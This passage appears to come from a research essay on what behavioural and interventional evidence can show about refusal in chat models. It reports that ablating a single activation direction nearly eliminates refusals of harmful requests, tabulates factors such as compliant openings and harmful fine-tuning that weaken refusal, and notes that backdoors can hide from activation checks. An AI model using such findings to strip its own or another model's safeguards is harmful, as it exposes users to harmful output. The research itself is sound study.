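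Interventions can show that a model uses something, but not that it uses nothing else. In five chat models, He and colleagues needed 120 to 200 trials to show that there is a direction whose removal stops more than 90% of refusals. With the direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 harmful requests, down from between 65% and 91%. The trials don't show that this direction is the only one that matters, so they don't fully support He and colleagues' conclusion that refusals depend on one direction. Ruling out other directions would be harder than ruling out every pair of attention heads, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 trials per model in their other experiments, because there are infinitely many possible directions.

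Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the system. For someone who wants to stop a model from complying, a direction that reliably restores refusal may be enough. But this reply also lowers the standard for behavioural evidence, because a rule such as "this model complies if the answer opens with agreement" predicts a lot without describing the model's internals.

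### Claims within and beyond reach

The table sorts the kinds of claim made in the earlier cases by what behaviour alone can do for them.

| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model can still give harmful answers | Can support it | One clear example is enough |
| Two models differ inside | Can support it | They answer the same prompts differently |
| An image or a compliant opening weakens refusal | Can support it | Nothing else in the input has changed |
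| A particular explanation is wrong | Can support it | The explanation implies outputs that don't occur |
| The model represents the harm while it complies | Can suggest it | The model calls its answer harmful, but the question may have prompted this |
| Languages share a refusal mechanism | Can suggest it | Harmful fine-tuning in one language weakens refusals in others |
| Two models refuse in the same way internally | Cannot reach it | Different computations can give the same refusals |
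| Refusal depends on certain layers, heads or directions | Cannot reach it | Many arrangements would give the same outputs |
| The model has no hidden harmful behaviour | Cannot reach it | Untested prompts always remain |

Like behavioural tests, examining activations doesn't establish that a model has no backdoor, because a backdoor may leave no trace in the activations until a prompt contains the trigger. Any backdoor must be in the weights all along, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights well enough to rule one out.
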